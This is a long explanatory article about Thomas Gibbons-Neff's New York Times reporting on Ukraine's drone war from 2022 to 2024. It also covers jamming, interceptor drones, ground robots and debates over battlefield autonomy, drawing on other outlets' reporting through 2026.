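# Thomas Gibbons-Neff's reporting on Ukraine's drone war and battlefield autonomy

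## Who is Thomas Gibbons-Neff, and what did the Ukraine reporting cover?

Thomas Gibbons-Neff is an American journalist and former Marine infantryman who covered Russia's war in Ukraine for The New York Times, on and off, from 2022 to 2024. In the two years after Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, small, cheap drones became one of the main ways soldiers on both sides killed each other, and both armies learned to counter the drones with radio signals. Gibbons-Neff saw part of that change from trenches and workshops, and stopped covering the war before weapons that steer themselves came into wide use.

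### From the Marines to Ukraine

Gibbons-Neff served in an infantry battalion, the 1st Battalion, 6th Marines, from 2007 to 2011 and deployed twice to Afghanistan, according to an author note at War on the Rocks, a national-security website. During his second deployment, in February 2010, the battalion joined the assault on Marjah, a Taliban-held district in Helmand province. He was then a 22-year-old corporal leading a small team, and two of its members were wounded on the first day, he recalled in *This Marine-turned-journalist interviewed the Taliban commander he had fought against* (2022), on NPR's Fresh Air.

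Gibbons-Neff then studied for an English degree at Georgetown University. While there, Gibbons-Neff led the student veterans' association, helped edit the student newspaper and wrote essays for War on the Rocks, according to the university's *Thomas Gibbons-Neff, English Major and Marine*. One essay, from November 2013, was titled "Killing and the Drone Warrior".

Gibbons-Neff's first job at a big newspaper was at The Washington Post, which in 2015 published Gibbons-Neff's reporting from eastern Ukraine, where the army was fighting Russian-backed separatists. That August, *Infantry Combat from Modern Ukraine back to World War I* (Gibbons-Neff, Gudmundsson and Evans, 2015) discussed the fighting as part of the history of infantry combat. Gibbons-Neff joined the Times in 2017 to cover the Pentagon, moved to Kabul in 2020 and became bureau chief there, Talking Biz News reported. A Times assignment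 in 2022 brought Gibbons-Neff back to Ukraine, and by December 2023 the New York radio station WNYC was introducing Gibbons-Neff as the paper's Ukraine correspondent.

Gibbons-Neff's Ukraine work ended in 2024. On November 20 of that year, the gun-rights site Bearing Arms published *New York Times Reporter Talks About His Own Gun Ownership* (2024), a somewhat suspicious response to the Times's new reporter on American gun culture. In a podcast of March 17, 2025, The Reload's *New York Times Gun Culture Reporter Thomas Gibbons-Neff On His New Beat* (2025), Gibbons-Neff said he had proposed the beat to his editors himself. He said Ukraine had left him "a little freaked out" after too long spent "activated, nonstop", and that his background would still be useful in covering guns.

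### The Ukraine articles

The Japan Times prints New York Times articles under license and keeps a dated page of those with Gibbons-Neff's byline. It has 28 about Ukraine, from April 2022 to April 2024. (The dates below are those of the Japanese printings, which can trail New York by a day or more.)

The earliest entries at The Japan Times are about occupation and artillery. An article of April 4, 2022 described Trostyanets, a town that Russian forces had held for a month. An April 9 article reported on land mines with timers scattered over a small town in the northeast, and one on April 17 described the war's shift from populated areas near Kyiv to open flatland. A May 9 article followed Ukrainian troops pushing out from Kharkiv one village at a time. Articles that summer covered Ukraine's path into the European Union (June 24), missile strikes against homes (July 3) and what US officials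 described as Iran's plan to supply Russia with hundreds of drones (July 18). Two September articles were about the Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the headline of the second, on September 19, mentioned the "mobilized inmates and drones" that the attackers now faced.

The following winter, the articles covered a wider range of subjects. The Japan Times ran articles on surgeons working in the dark under missile strikes (November 25), worn-out artillery whose barrels the US was replacing in Poland (November 26), divided loyalties in the liberated town of Sviatohirsk (December 12), the failures of the Russian army (December 18), and emergency crews in the ruined city of Lyman (December 31). An article on January 8, 2023 described a visit to a workshop where Ukrainians built grenades to drop from the air. Articles on American shells stored in Israel, Western tanks, and Russian deaths around Bakhmut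 followed within a month, and one on American volunteers who lied about their military records appeared in late March.

From April 2023, several entries rely on documents and officials as much as on reporting from the front: two April articles on leaked US intelligence papers, a June 18 article on improving Russian tactics, and an August 19 article that reported close to 500,000 dead and wounded on both sides. A June 3 article covered deaths outside a locked air-raid shelter in Kyiv. Later articles covered snipers (October 1), secret river operations near Kherson (November 7), and Russia regaining the upper hand in the east (January 14, 2024). The last entry, from April 11, 2024, was about young men waiting for the draft after Ukraine lowered the draft age from 27 to 25.

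Two of the 28 headlines contain the word "drones", one on a story about Iranian supply and the other on a story about a ground offensive. The grenade workshop article also has drones close to its center, which brings the total to three, or about one in nine.

Headlines are a crude measure, since drones also appear in articles about trenches and casualties. The list also lacks an October 2023 essay about a sniper mission and the March 2024 article on jamming, which is the most technical thing Gibbons-Neff wrote about drones. Readers also can't tell from a shared byline who did which part. Still, the proportion seems about right, because Gibbons-Neff never had a technology beat and was a war correspondent who encountered drones because soldiers did.

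### Drones, jamming and who picks the target

The main weapon in this reporting is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, fast drone that a pilot flies through its own camera. It usually carries explosives and is destroyed when it strikes. In *How Suicide Drones Transformed the Front Lines in Ukraine*, C.J. Chivers (2025), another Times reporter, described one as a quadcopter narrower than a duck's wingspan and traced the type back to consumer drones that Ukrainians, who were outnumbered, rigged with explosives. Its advantage over artillery is that the pilot can choose the exact spot to hit. *A Thousand Snipers in the Sky* (Santora, Jakes and colleagues, 2025) described a Ukrainian crew whose American-made Bradley fighting vehicle took a mortar round without much harm. Small drones then attacked the vehicle's weak points, and one hit the hatch above the commander, who lost an arm.

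The pilot sends commands to the drone by radio and receives video back, which makes the drone vulnerable to jamming. Some drones also use satellite signals to navigate. Jamming drowns out one of these signals with a stronger one on the same frequency. It is one branch of electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment.

Much of a jammer's advantage comes from being closer to the drone than the pilot is. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 5 kilometers from its pilot and 100 meters from a vehicle with a jammer, and both transmitters are equally powerful. The jammer is 50 times closer, so its signal reaches the drone 50 × 50 = 2,500 times stronger than the pilot's commands. A drone can therefore fly well for most of its route and lose contact with its pilot just short of the target.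 The drone's video is received beside the pilot, where the jammer and the drone are about equally far away. The jammer can drown out the video only if it is more powerful than the drone's small transmitter, which it usually is. Hills and low flying make things worse for the pilot because they block the signal altogether.

Fiber-optic drones send video and commands through a thin cable that unwinds in flight, so an enemy can't jam them as it can radio-controlled drones (Black, 2025, *Russian Drone Warfare*).

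Large numbers of such drones create a kill zone, the strip on both sides of the front where drones can see and strike almost anything that moves. Its width varies. According to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research center, Ukraine's "Drone Line", a program that brought together five of the best drone units in February 2025, aimed for a zone of 10–15 kilometers. For soldiers, the old front line has become a broad band where any movement can be fatal, according to *Ukrainian drones have upended NATO doctrines and paralyzed Russian army*, a summary of reporting by The Times of London on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET.

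Drones differ in how much of an attack a person controls. With remote piloting, a person finds the target, chooses it and steers the drone into it. With terminal guidance, the person still chooses the target, but software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, where jamming is worst. Washington Monthly interviewed a specialist called Fin who tries to bring down Russian drones before their target recognition switches on and locks onto something, after which cutting the pilot's signal may have no effect.

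A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks a particular target without a person approving that choice. For example, a soldier might mark a square on a map and launch a drone to hit any vehicle it finds there. The soldier has approved a place and a type of object, but software chooses which vehicle to hit, so the drone is fully autonomous for that attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that Ukrainian forces tried something similar near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Once switched to a "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

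These boundaries are still in dispute. In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the official definition should cover all the software used from finding a target to striking it. Under that definition, a drone flown by a human pilot could still be the final part of a heavily automated system.

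### How Gibbons-Neff worked

Much of the front-line reporting came from visits to small units. Photo captions describe a 68th Brigade trench about 500 yards from a Russian position and an abandoned building where a sniper called Bart watched Russian lines. Bart is a call sign, the nickname a soldier uses on the radio. Articles use call signs because Ukrainian military rules discourage full names. Gibbons-Neff worked with Ukrainian journalists, notably Natalia Yermak, who shared many of the bylines, and consulted outside analysts about things a squad in a trench couldn't know.

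Gibbons-Neff's military service helped him gain access. His October 2023 essay followed a Ukrainian sniper, Raptor, whose team let him come along because, he wrote, "They trusted that I had done the thing". Karl Marlantes, a novelist who fought in Vietnam as a Marine officer, thought this explained why the article existed. In *A New York Times profile of a Ukranian sniper*, Marlantes wrote that snipers are a club within a club and seldom talk to outsiders. The same closeness can bias a reporter, as Gibbons-Neff acknowledged. He admitted to something like jealousy of Raptor's clear reasons for killing and called that feeling a trap.

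On Fresh Air, Gibbons-Neff said "that's not the case at all" of the assumption that two deployments teach a reporter about a country, because an infantryman is busy trying to stay alive and leaves knowing a lot about violence and little about the place. Gibbons-Neff told The Reload that military service had helped in practical ways. It taught the reporter how to move around in danger, now without a rifle, and to be careful with terminology, because knowledgeable readers are quickest to dismiss a reporter who uses the wrong term for a weapon.

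Reporting of this kind is good at showing how a weapon works for the people who use it, including what they build by hand, what fails and what they fear, but it is a poor way to estimate rates. If a reporter spent a day with a crew and saw four of ten drones hit, the true hit rate could lie anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent (the usual 95 percent interval), even if those ten flights were a fair sample of the whole front. They would not be, because armies decide which crews receive visitors. Chivers went through footage of thousands of attacks, which solves the problem of small numbers but probably not the problem of selection, since a unit has more reason to share its hits than its misses. In the sniper essay, Gibbons-Neff described official casualty counts as "inflated, closely guarded and impossible to verify".

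The reporting mostly lacks the Russian side, apart from what prisoners, documents and Ukrainian soldiers supply. Gibbons-Neff knew from experience in Marjah how much that matters. The Marines there believed that Taliban fighters fled after a firefight. Gibbons-Neff went back in 2021 and learned from Mullah Abdul Rahim Gulab, a commander who had fought there, that the fighters had dropped their rifles, walked up to the Americans and greeted them. A Ukrainian crew's account of what Russian jammers can do needs caution too, because sincere and observant soldiers can still be wrong about the people shooting at them.

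Gibbons-Neff uncovered some secrets, including the river operations near Kherson, but a unit can reveal only what it knows and is willing to tell. In January 2025, US officials disclosed that American money had helped Ukraine start and expand its drone production. Political Wire's *U.S. Reveals Once Secret Support for Ukraine Drones* (2025) quotes the Times as saying that this support had largely stayed "in the shadows". The test near Chasiv Yar reportedly took place around the middle of 2024 and became public only on June 10, 2026, according to Small Wars Journal.

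By then Gibbons-Neff was writing about American gun owners. Gibbons-Neff appears never to have written an article mainly about drones that find their own targets, uncrewed ground vehicles (wheeled or tracked robots that carry supplies, wounded soldiers or weapons) or interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight. The evidence on those weapons comes from other reporters, at the Times and elsewhere.

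## What did the reporting of 2022 and 2023 show about drones and the soldiers beneath them?

In most of Gibbons-Neff's articles from 2022 and 2023, drones were used to find targets, such as a trench, a parked truck or a howitzer, and send back their locations for artillery to strike. Drones that carried explosives became more common over those two years, but the soldiers in the articles still had to dig, hide, storm trenches and make do with whatever shells arrived.

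### Finding targets from the air

Five months into the invasion, *As Russia Runs Low on Drones, Iran Plans to Step In* (Schmitt, Gibbons-Neff and Ismay, 2022) reported that Russia was using the Orlan-10, a small fixed-wing aircraft, and commercial quadcopters to find targets for its guns. Ukrainian soldiers in the eastern Donbas region said that Russia returned their artillery fire almost at once, which they attributed partly to drones. Ukrainian crews parked under trees and concealed their guns, but pro-Russian channels kept posting videos of Ukrainian equipment blowing up beneath a loitering drone. The Russian drones didn't last long, and analysts estimated that Ukrainian fire, jamming and Russian mistakes had brought down about 50 Orlan-10s.

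Russia looked to Iran for replacements. US officials expected Iran to provide as many as 300 drones and to begin training Russian troops within weeks, according to the text in The Japan Times (2022). Russian officials had visited an Iranian airfield that June to inspect two models that can both watch and attack, the Shahed-129 and Shahed-191, according to a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). But a different model, the Shahed-136, came to matter most. It is a long-range attack drone that crashes into its target. Most people now mean this model when they say "Shahed", and Russia builds its own version, the Geran. The July article was right about the supplier, but its evidence pointed to other models.

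Shahed-136 drones struck around Odesa that September, in what The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report* called by far their most concentrated use up to then. The September 19 article on Gibbons-Neff's list, in The Japan Times (2022), described Ukrainian troops inching forward in the Donbas and near the Black Sea against an army that was now using convicts and Iranian drones. This suggests that Russia was short of trained soldiers and aircraft and was looking for cheap supplies of both. Ukraine kept up its pressure more traditionally, by hitting the supply lines of thousands of Russian soldiers on the western bank of the Dnieper.

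By the following spring the Russians were using drones more skillfully. For the June 2023 article on Russian tactics, The New York Times interviewed 17 Ukrainian soldiers, a Russian prisoner, foreign fighters and Western officials, and obtained a report on an ambush near Bakhmut that March. A dozen or so soldiers had gone to reinforce a trench and came under fire from the tree line within minutes. One died and nine were wounded. Russian armored columns no longer rushed into places where Ukraine could easily destroy them. Russian troops first located the Ukrainian trenches with drones, small probing attacks and sometimes just shouting. A Carnegie Endowment study (2024) supports the article's main point, finding that Russia greatly expanded its use of drones and electronic warfare in 2023, though its way of fighting still led to heavy losses of soldiers and equipment.

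The most detailed account was *Weary Soldiers, Unreliable Munitions* (Gibbons-Neff, Yermak and colleagues, July 2023), which drew on a month of reporting and a dozen visits to the front in the Donetsk and Kharkiv regions. Outside Avdiivka, soldiers of the 53rd Mechanized Brigade watched drone video on flat-screen televisions in an underground command room.

The New York Times followed one strike from start to finish. A Ukrainian drone spotted soil piling up beside a trench as a Russian soldier dug. A new trench would bring the Russians closer and give Ukrainian infantry one more position to storm, so he was a priority target. Someone sent the coordinates by smartphone over Starlink, a satellite internet service, and minutes later rounds from an automatic grenade launcher exploded on either side of him. The Ukrainians relied mostly on small Chinese-made drones, messaging apps and Ukrainian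 mapping software.

Soldiers could still hide from drones to some extent. Near Kreminna, they buried their trash to keep it out of view. Near Siversk, a howitzer crew pulled back its netting, fired twice and covered the gun again. About 20 minutes after one salvo, Russian forces fired back with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The crew thought the Russians had chosen these weapons because they didn't know the gun's exact position. Hiding has since become much harder. Fortune (2026) reported in February that drones had made it effectively impossible for either side to mass large numbers of troops in secret.

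### Improvised weapons

*In Ukrainian Workshops, the Quest To Build the Perfect Drone-Dropped Grenade* (Gibbons-Neff and Yermak, 2023) described a drone team in the eastern city of Sloviansk whose commander used the call sign Graf. The team had already become expert at dropping munitions on Russian troops from a DJI Mavic 3, a Chinese consumer quadcopter. It wanted a grenade that could destroy a tank, but the best one it had was made to kill people and was not effective against tanks.

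Graf told Gibbons-Neff that the appeal was financial, since the team would be using a $3,000 drone and a $200 grenade against a $3 million tank. Even if the team lost a drone on every flight, it could fail more than 900 times for each tank destroyed and still come out ahead. This calculation leaves out the crew, whose lives and training are harder to value in dollars, and it assumed a grenade that didn't exist yet. But it explains why soldiers kept experimenting when most attempts failed.

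According to the article, Ukraine led in small drones because junior commanders could decide how to use them and drone teams faced little bureaucracy. A team that found something useful could share it in a chat group, and other units could soon be using it with little oversight. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones at the research organization CNA, said the Russians were "only getting there now". Ukraine did not keep that lead for long in every type of drone. By July, Ukrainian gun and tank crews were going to great lengths to hide from the Lancet, a Russian drone that dives into its target, and some had welded homemade armor onto their turrets. Soldiers in an electronic warfare unit said they had no way to jam it.

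### What was left to the infantry

The command room outside Avdiivka worked well for defense. Attacking was harder, partly because the attackers left their internet connection behind. An assault team that saw a target had to radio someone who was online, and Russia jammed the radios. In the south, soldiers tried to solve this by wiring Starlink to an armored troop carrier, but friendly fire hit the antenna during the assault.

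When the infantry did take a trench, Russian artillery often shelled it until the Ukrainians had to leave. The July article reported that elite units near Bakhmut could attack well, but elsewhere months of fighting had left few soldiers who could, and their replacements were sometimes older men who had just been drafted. A commander whose platoon had taken dozens of casualties asked how anyone could expect a 40-year-old to fight well in the infantry. A squad from the 59th Brigade, aged 25 to 40 and not yet in combat, repeatedly practiced the same trench assault in the June heat.

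Artillery crews fired shells of the same caliber from Pakistan, Poland, Bulgaria and Iran, and had to change their aim according to where a shell was made and sometimes how old it was. Accuracy varied so much that units needed more shells to hit a target, at a time when shells were scarce. A drone can show a crew exactly where a Russian mortar is, but that helps much less if the crew can't predict where its shells will land. Some of the older ammunition also damaged the guns and injured the crews.

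Medical care also affected how many soldiers died. Volunteers said that field hospitals that had closed after the battle for Bakhmut were open again. In August 2023, The New York Times' *Troop Deaths and Injuries in Ukraine War Near 500,000, U.S. Officials Say*, also on Gibbons-Neff's list, reported that a lack of rapid medical care had added to the toll. The officials warned that the total was hard to estimate because they believed Moscow routinely undercounted its dead and wounded.

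### The snipers

The snipers in the autumn 2023 articles were infantrymen, and drones were making their job much harder. *Four Seconds to Impact* (Gibbons-Neff and Yermak, 2023) describes a four-man team, led by Bart, that watched a Russian position in southern Ukraine from a ruined building just over a mile away. A bullet takes four seconds to cover that distance. A person walking normally moves five or six meters in that time, so the sniper needs a target who is standing still, or has to guess correctly where the target will be. The pilot of an FPV drone, by contrast, can keep correcting its course until impact.

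Drones and thermal sights could also expose a sniper's body heat through ordinary camouflage, and each shot produced dust, smoke and sometimes a flash. The New York Times found that snipers had therefore become choosier about their targets. An ordinary soldier might not be worth the risk, while a machine-gunner, an officer or another sniper probably was. One Ukrainian team spotted a group of Russian snipers and killed them with artillery so that none would escape. "No video, no kill," said the commander of Bart's team, which filmed its shots partly because snipers competed with drone units for resources.

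Nobody on the team fired that day. An FPV drone appeared in the afternoon, and three mortar rounds landed nearby. Toward dusk the snipers noticed a possible machine-gun position at the back of a distant room. They decided to report it, and a unit would send an exploding drone. Here people found the target and a drone would attack it, the reverse of the usual arrangement in the July article.

The article called snipers "no less essential" than they were in World War I, but its own evidence is more mixed. Much of a sniper's work is scouting, protecting assault troops and locating targets for artillery, and drones were taking over a good part of this work. There were also few snipers, perhaps a few thousand by instructors' estimates, and most were marksmen who shoot at about 300 yards. Some complained that commanders cared more about training soldiers to storm trenches.

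The first-person essay about Raptor, published on October 21 and reprinted by The Irish Times (2023), followed the same team. During the mission, Raptor stood in a stairwell and tried to explain why he killed people. "They might not want to be here, but they are here," he said of the Russians. The day ended without a shot, and the snipers offered their visitors dinner and apologized for not having killed anyone.

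The novelist Marlantes admired the essay but questioned its use of "indoctrinated." Gibbons-Neff wrote that it had taken years to see how indoctrinated the Marines in Afghanistan were. Marlantes doubted that any military is smart enough to turn people into killers. He thought it only strips away the thin layer of civilization that restrains them. In his view, soldiers then kill by thinking of the enemy as an animal, but this wears off, often decades later, and they see a frightened 18-year-old instead. Marlantes guessed that Raptor might find this easier to live with, because he was defending his own people from rape and torture.

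Marlantes also distinguished snipers from other infantry. A sniper's target usually doesn't know he is in a fight, so the sniper has more chance to think before shooting. The same seems true of many drone pilots, who may also see the person they are about to kill quite clearly. Marlantes didn't discuss drone pilots, and Gibbons-Neff's essay mentioned drones only in passing, as one source of the videos of killings that people shared online. Still, many pilots are probably familiar with what Raptor was struggling with in the stairwell.

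### From 300 Iranian drones to 6,500 a month

The Iranian plan of July 2022 grew much larger than the article anticipated. By that December, Iran had supplied more than 1,700 drones of various kinds, according to Ukrainian military intelligence figures in the USIP timeline. Russia then began making its own under a deal that cost an estimated $2 billion, The Spokesman-Review reported in May 2025. The Russian factory at Yelabuga now reportedly makes more than 5,500 a month, according to CSIS, whose satellite images show it still expanding in early 2026.

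Russia launched about 6,500 long-range drones in March 2026 and more than 1,000 got through, according to Ukrainian air force data in Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026). At that rate, the 300 drones in the original plan would last about a day and a half. Reuters could not verify the Ukrainian numbers, and the Russian defense ministry didn't respond to its questions.

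Cheap interceptor drones have become one of Ukraine's main defenses against Russian attack drones. A crew picks up a Shahed on radar and has a few minutes before it moves out of range. The pilot steers toward the dot on the radar until the Shahed appears in the interceptor's camera, then flies at it and detonates the interceptor. Yuriy Cherevashenko, a senior Ukrainian air force commander, told Reuters that interceptors now bring down 40 percent of Russia's long-range attack drones, up from around 25 percent in the winter. Jamming, machine guns, helicopters and fighter jets stop others.

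The economics resemble Graf's, but here the cheap drone is on defense. CSIS estimated that a Shahed costs Russia $35,000 to make. Ukrainian manufacturers say their interceptors cost several thousand dollars each, and the cheapest less than $1,500. Borys, who commands a platoon of interceptor crews, said it would be worth using 50 drones to stop one Shahed. Even at $1,500 each, 50 interceptors cost $75,000, more than twice as much as the Shahed, so his argument depends on the value of what the Shahed would have hit, and he is surely right if that is a power station or an apartment block.

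It's less clear whether interceptors can keep up with Shaheds. The first interceptor to destroy one, in early 2025, became ineffective after four months because Russia raised the Shahed's speed from 170 kilometers per hour to over 200. Ukraine then built interceptors that reach 300. Cherevashenko says 15–20 percent of Shaheds now have jet engines and can fly at 400, and Ukrainian manufacturers are developing jet interceptors in response. Weather is also a problem. Borys's crews once made ten launches in a night without finding a Shahed, and on a foggy night in March they gave up.

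The defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to stop 95 percent of the drones. The rate was just over 85 percent in February, and he put it at 90 percent in April. Out of 6,500 drones, 975 get through at 85 percent, 650 at 90 and 325 at 95.

### Can robots replace the infantry?

The commander who complained about 40-year-old recruits in 2023 was describing a shortage that Ukraine still has. One response is to use uncrewed ground vehicles, which Ukraine's army sent on more than 9,000 front-line missions in March 2026, up from 2,900 in November 2025. These Ukrainian defense ministry figures appear in *The killer robots are coming*, a New York Times article published after Gibbons-Neff had left the war and reprinted in The Star. The March total is almost 300 missions a day on a front of more than 1,000 kilometers. The article attributes all of the missions to armed vehicles, but it also reports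 that robots mostly carry supplies and wounded soldiers, so the count may well include trips by unarmed vehicles.

In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian robots. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps had sent several small vehicles, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, toward a trench in the Kharkiv region where it had earlier lost soldiers. A drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way, and one robot blew itself up at the position while the others waited. The Russians then signalled on a sheet of cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and two soldiers walked out. In a video that also promotes Ukrainian weapons to foreign partners, Zelenskyy has presented the attack as proof that Ukraine can seize positions with machines alone.

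A more elaborate attack followed in February 2026 at a school in Kupiansk, where Russian soldiers had covered the windows with nets to keep drones out. Ukrainian robots, controlled from a city far from the front, drove there at night in a snowstorm. One fired rockets to force the Russians away from the windows, and two others exploded in or beside the building, which collapsed on at least nine soldiers, according to the Ukrainian officer who planned the attack.

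Ground robots find it harder to hold a position than to take one. Most last about 24 hours before the battery runs out or the Russians find and destroy them. Soldiers then have to go in to hold the trench, or at least change the batteries. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) relays the best counterexample, a claim by the Ukrainian army that a single robot with a machine gun, from the same 3rd Army Corps, held a position for 45 days with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. That would mean about 22 service stops, and each time either someone had to reach the robot or the robot had to leave its post. People were therefore still closely involved, even if none lived in the trench.

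David Kirichenko, who wrote the Atlantic Council article, thinks robots can't replace infantry because when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers have to clear the buildings and stay there. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, says robots already keep some people away from the front, but the technology is not good enough to replace people at scale. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) adds that robots on wheels or tracks get stuck on ground that a soldier could climb, jump or wade across.

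The case for robots is much stronger in supply and rescue. The Atlantic Council cites a November 2025 BBC report that robots were bringing up to 90 percent of supplies to Ukrainian front-line positions around Pokrovsk. They could also help with the slow medical care that raised the death toll in 2023. Marlantes noted that looking after a wounded soldier takes two more out of the fight, at least for a while. Using robots to collect the wounded reduces the number of soldiers diverted.

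Casualty figures so far give little sign that machines are fighting in place of people. The August 2023 total of nearly 500,000 dead and wounded averages about 28,000 a month. The CSIS estimates that Fortune reported in February 2026 were as high as 1.8 million, which implies more than 40,000 a month after August 2023. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different sources, and casualties might have been even higher without robots.

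Part of the disagreement is about what "replace" means. People still drive most of these vehicles by remote control, so a robot can take over a soldier's risk without greatly reducing the number of soldiers an army needs. RAND points out that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed, which matters a great deal to a country short of people. But remote control requires a constant link. Jamming, weather or terrain can break a radio connection, and a fiber-optic cable limits the robot's range and can snap under fire.

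## What did the March 2024 report find about jamming?

On March 12, 2024, The New York Times published an article by Gibbons-Neff and Yurii Shyvala about a Ukrainian drone team near Kreminna, in the east. The team flew three attacks with FPV drones and hit nothing. The article used the flights to explain how Russia had gained an advantage in a kind of warfare that Ukraine had led a year earlier.

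### Three flights near Kreminna

The effect of jamming on an FPV drone depends on which signal the drone loses. If it loses the pilot's commands, it either continues on its last course or cuts its motors and falls, depending on its settings. If it loses the video link, it still responds to commands, but the pilot sees static and has to guess where it is going. Losing satellite navigation matters less, because the pilot steers by sight.

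The team near Kreminna lost its first two drones to jamming, which cuts the command signal most easily as a drone nears the enemy. The third got much closer before jamming hit it about a dozen yards from its target, a Russian trench, and the $500 drone exploded in a tree above. At 60 kilometers per hour, a drone covers that distance in about two-thirds of a second, so the pilot had no time to recover and correct its course.

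It is a little puzzling that the third drone got so far. Suppose the pilot was 5 kilometers away and the trench had a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. At 11 meters from the trench, the noise would be (5,000 ÷ 11)², or about 200,000, times stronger than the commands. A good control link can tolerate some noise, for example by hopping between frequencies, but not nearly that much. A link that could tolerate noise 100 times stronger than the commands would fail about 450 meters short of the trench, where the drone would be ten times closer to the jammer than to the pilot.

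The jammer probably wasn't transmitting at full strength on the right frequency the whole time. The Russians may have switched it on when they heard the drone, or trees and earth may have blocked its signal until the last moment. The pilot might also have lost the picture because the drone dropped below the treetops, which can look much like jamming. Crews usually see only what is on their screens, so they could be wrong about why a flight failed.

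The three misses in a row that Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala saw were probably fairly ordinary. About 60–80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, according to an estimate from the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank in London, that the Snake Island Institute cited in April 2025. At those rates, a team that flies three drones will miss with all three 22 to 51 percent of the time. The estimate covers failures of every kind and came about a year after the article. It also means that Ukraine spends $1,250 to $2,500 on $500 drones for each one that reaches its target.

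### Why Russia had the advantage

According to the article, Russia had the advantage because it had more jammers and coordinated its drones' flight paths with them. Coordination matters because a jammer blocks friendly drones on its frequency as well as enemy ones. A commander who knows when and where his drones will fly can have the jammers along that route switched off for a few minutes, or keep the drones' frequency clear.

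Ukraine found this harder because its drone teams belonged to many separate units, volunteers supplied much of their equipment, and the teams crowded onto the same frequencies. Two pilots using the same video channel near each other can ruin each other's picture. A unit can also bring down a neighboring unit's drone with a jammer if it doesn't know the drone is coming.

Gibbons-Neff and Yermak had credited this loose organization for Ukraine's lead in small drones in January 2023. The two accounts are compatible because small teams with little supervision are good at inventing things but can't divide up the radio spectrum by themselves. That coordination became more important as both armies flew more drones and set up more jammers.

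Other reporting from that winter supports the article. In the Financial Times' *Russia has the upper hand in electronic warfare with Ukraine* (2024), Jack Watling of RUSI said that Russia had held "a significant advantage" in electronic warfare throughout the war. A November 2023 New York Times article by another reporter, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *The invisible war in Ukraine being fought over radio waves*, began by describing drones crashing along Ukraine's front lines.

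But Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala also found that jamming was uneven along the front and that many Russian vehicles had no jammer. Jammers range from pocket-sized devices to truck-mounted arrays, according to the Kyiv Independent, and the small ones protect only a small area. Anyone listening for a strong jammer can also locate it. A crew that lost two drones over one trench might therefore have had more success against a truck a few kilometers away.

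### Why drones could not replace artillery

Ukraine was short of artillery shells in March 2024, and FPV drones filled part of the gap. Drones are more precise, but an ordinary shell has no radio link to jam. Guns can also hit a tree line with many shells within minutes, even in fog or rain, and keep everyone there from moving. A drone team usually attacks with one small charge at a time and needs a pilot for each drone. A Ukrainian commander in the article judged that drones could not win the war alone.

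Justin Bronk and Watling agreed with the commander in *Mass Precision Strike*, a 2024 RUSI study. They wrote that drones may take over some of artillery's jobs, but that armies still need the guns and that drones work best alongside artillery, air defense and electronic warfare. Bronk went further in 2025, writing that only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reached their targets and an even smaller share did decisive damage. He argues in UK Defence Journal's *New paper warns NATO against replacing firepower with drones* that Ukraine relied on drones out of necessity and that Western armies should not copy it.

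Drones were in short supply too. OSW reported in October 2025 that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. If "several hundred" means 500, at RUSI's failure rates 100 to 200 a month would have reached a target, or roughly three to seven a day for a whole brigade.

Drones have since become more important. According to *Is the Russia-Ukraine War Vibe Shift Real?* (Massicot, Miller and Weiss, 2026), by August 2026 the kill zone was 20 to 30 kilometers deep and neither side could really use tanks. Ukraine had recently defeated a Russian attack by 20 or 30 armored vehicles. Yet Dara Massicot, who had just returned from Ukraine, said the Ukrainians were still holding off Russian infantry with drones and artillery together, so the commander's judgment seems to have held up well.

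### How long does an advantage last?

People who follow this war often say that a technical advantage lasts only weeks or months before the enemy copies or counters it. Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian supply routes is a good test of that claim because it began with one clever modification and Russia had strong reasons to stop it.

Ukraine had used mid-range drones against air defenses, command posts and ammunition depots for more than a year. In early April 2026, it also began hunting supply trucks with them, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026). A key weapon was the Hornet, a $5,000 drone with a 5-kilogram warhead and a range of up to 200 kilometers, made by a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Soldiers in Ukraine's Azov Corps added a Starlink terminal, which greatly extended the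 drone's range and made it harder to jam.

The satellite link helps because the drone no longer needs a radio signal from a pilot on the ground. A Starlink antenna also receives mainly from the sky, so it picks up less noise from a jammer on the ground. A jammer can still disrupt the link if it is powerful or close enough.

The campaign grew quickly. Tochnyi, a group that checks war footage, confirmed the locations of 55 strikes on supply vehicles in April and 130 in May. In June, Marc Santora of the Times described the campaign in an article that The Star reprinted as *From front lines to middle ground*. Ukrainian officials told the Times that Ukraine could launch more than 5,000 mid- and long-range strikes a month. Santora reported fuel shortages, trouble rotating Russian troops and less Russian activity at the front. A drone commander with the call sign Whale warned that the advantage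 might not last.

By early July, about three months after the campaign began, Russia was responding by camouflaging cargo and installing powerful Starlink jammers, Ukrainian commanders and pilots told Reuters. Arab News ran the report as *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (2026). The Next Web's *Russia tries to jam Starlink to counter Ukraine's long-range drones* called Ukraine's dependence on a single American network the campaign's weak point.

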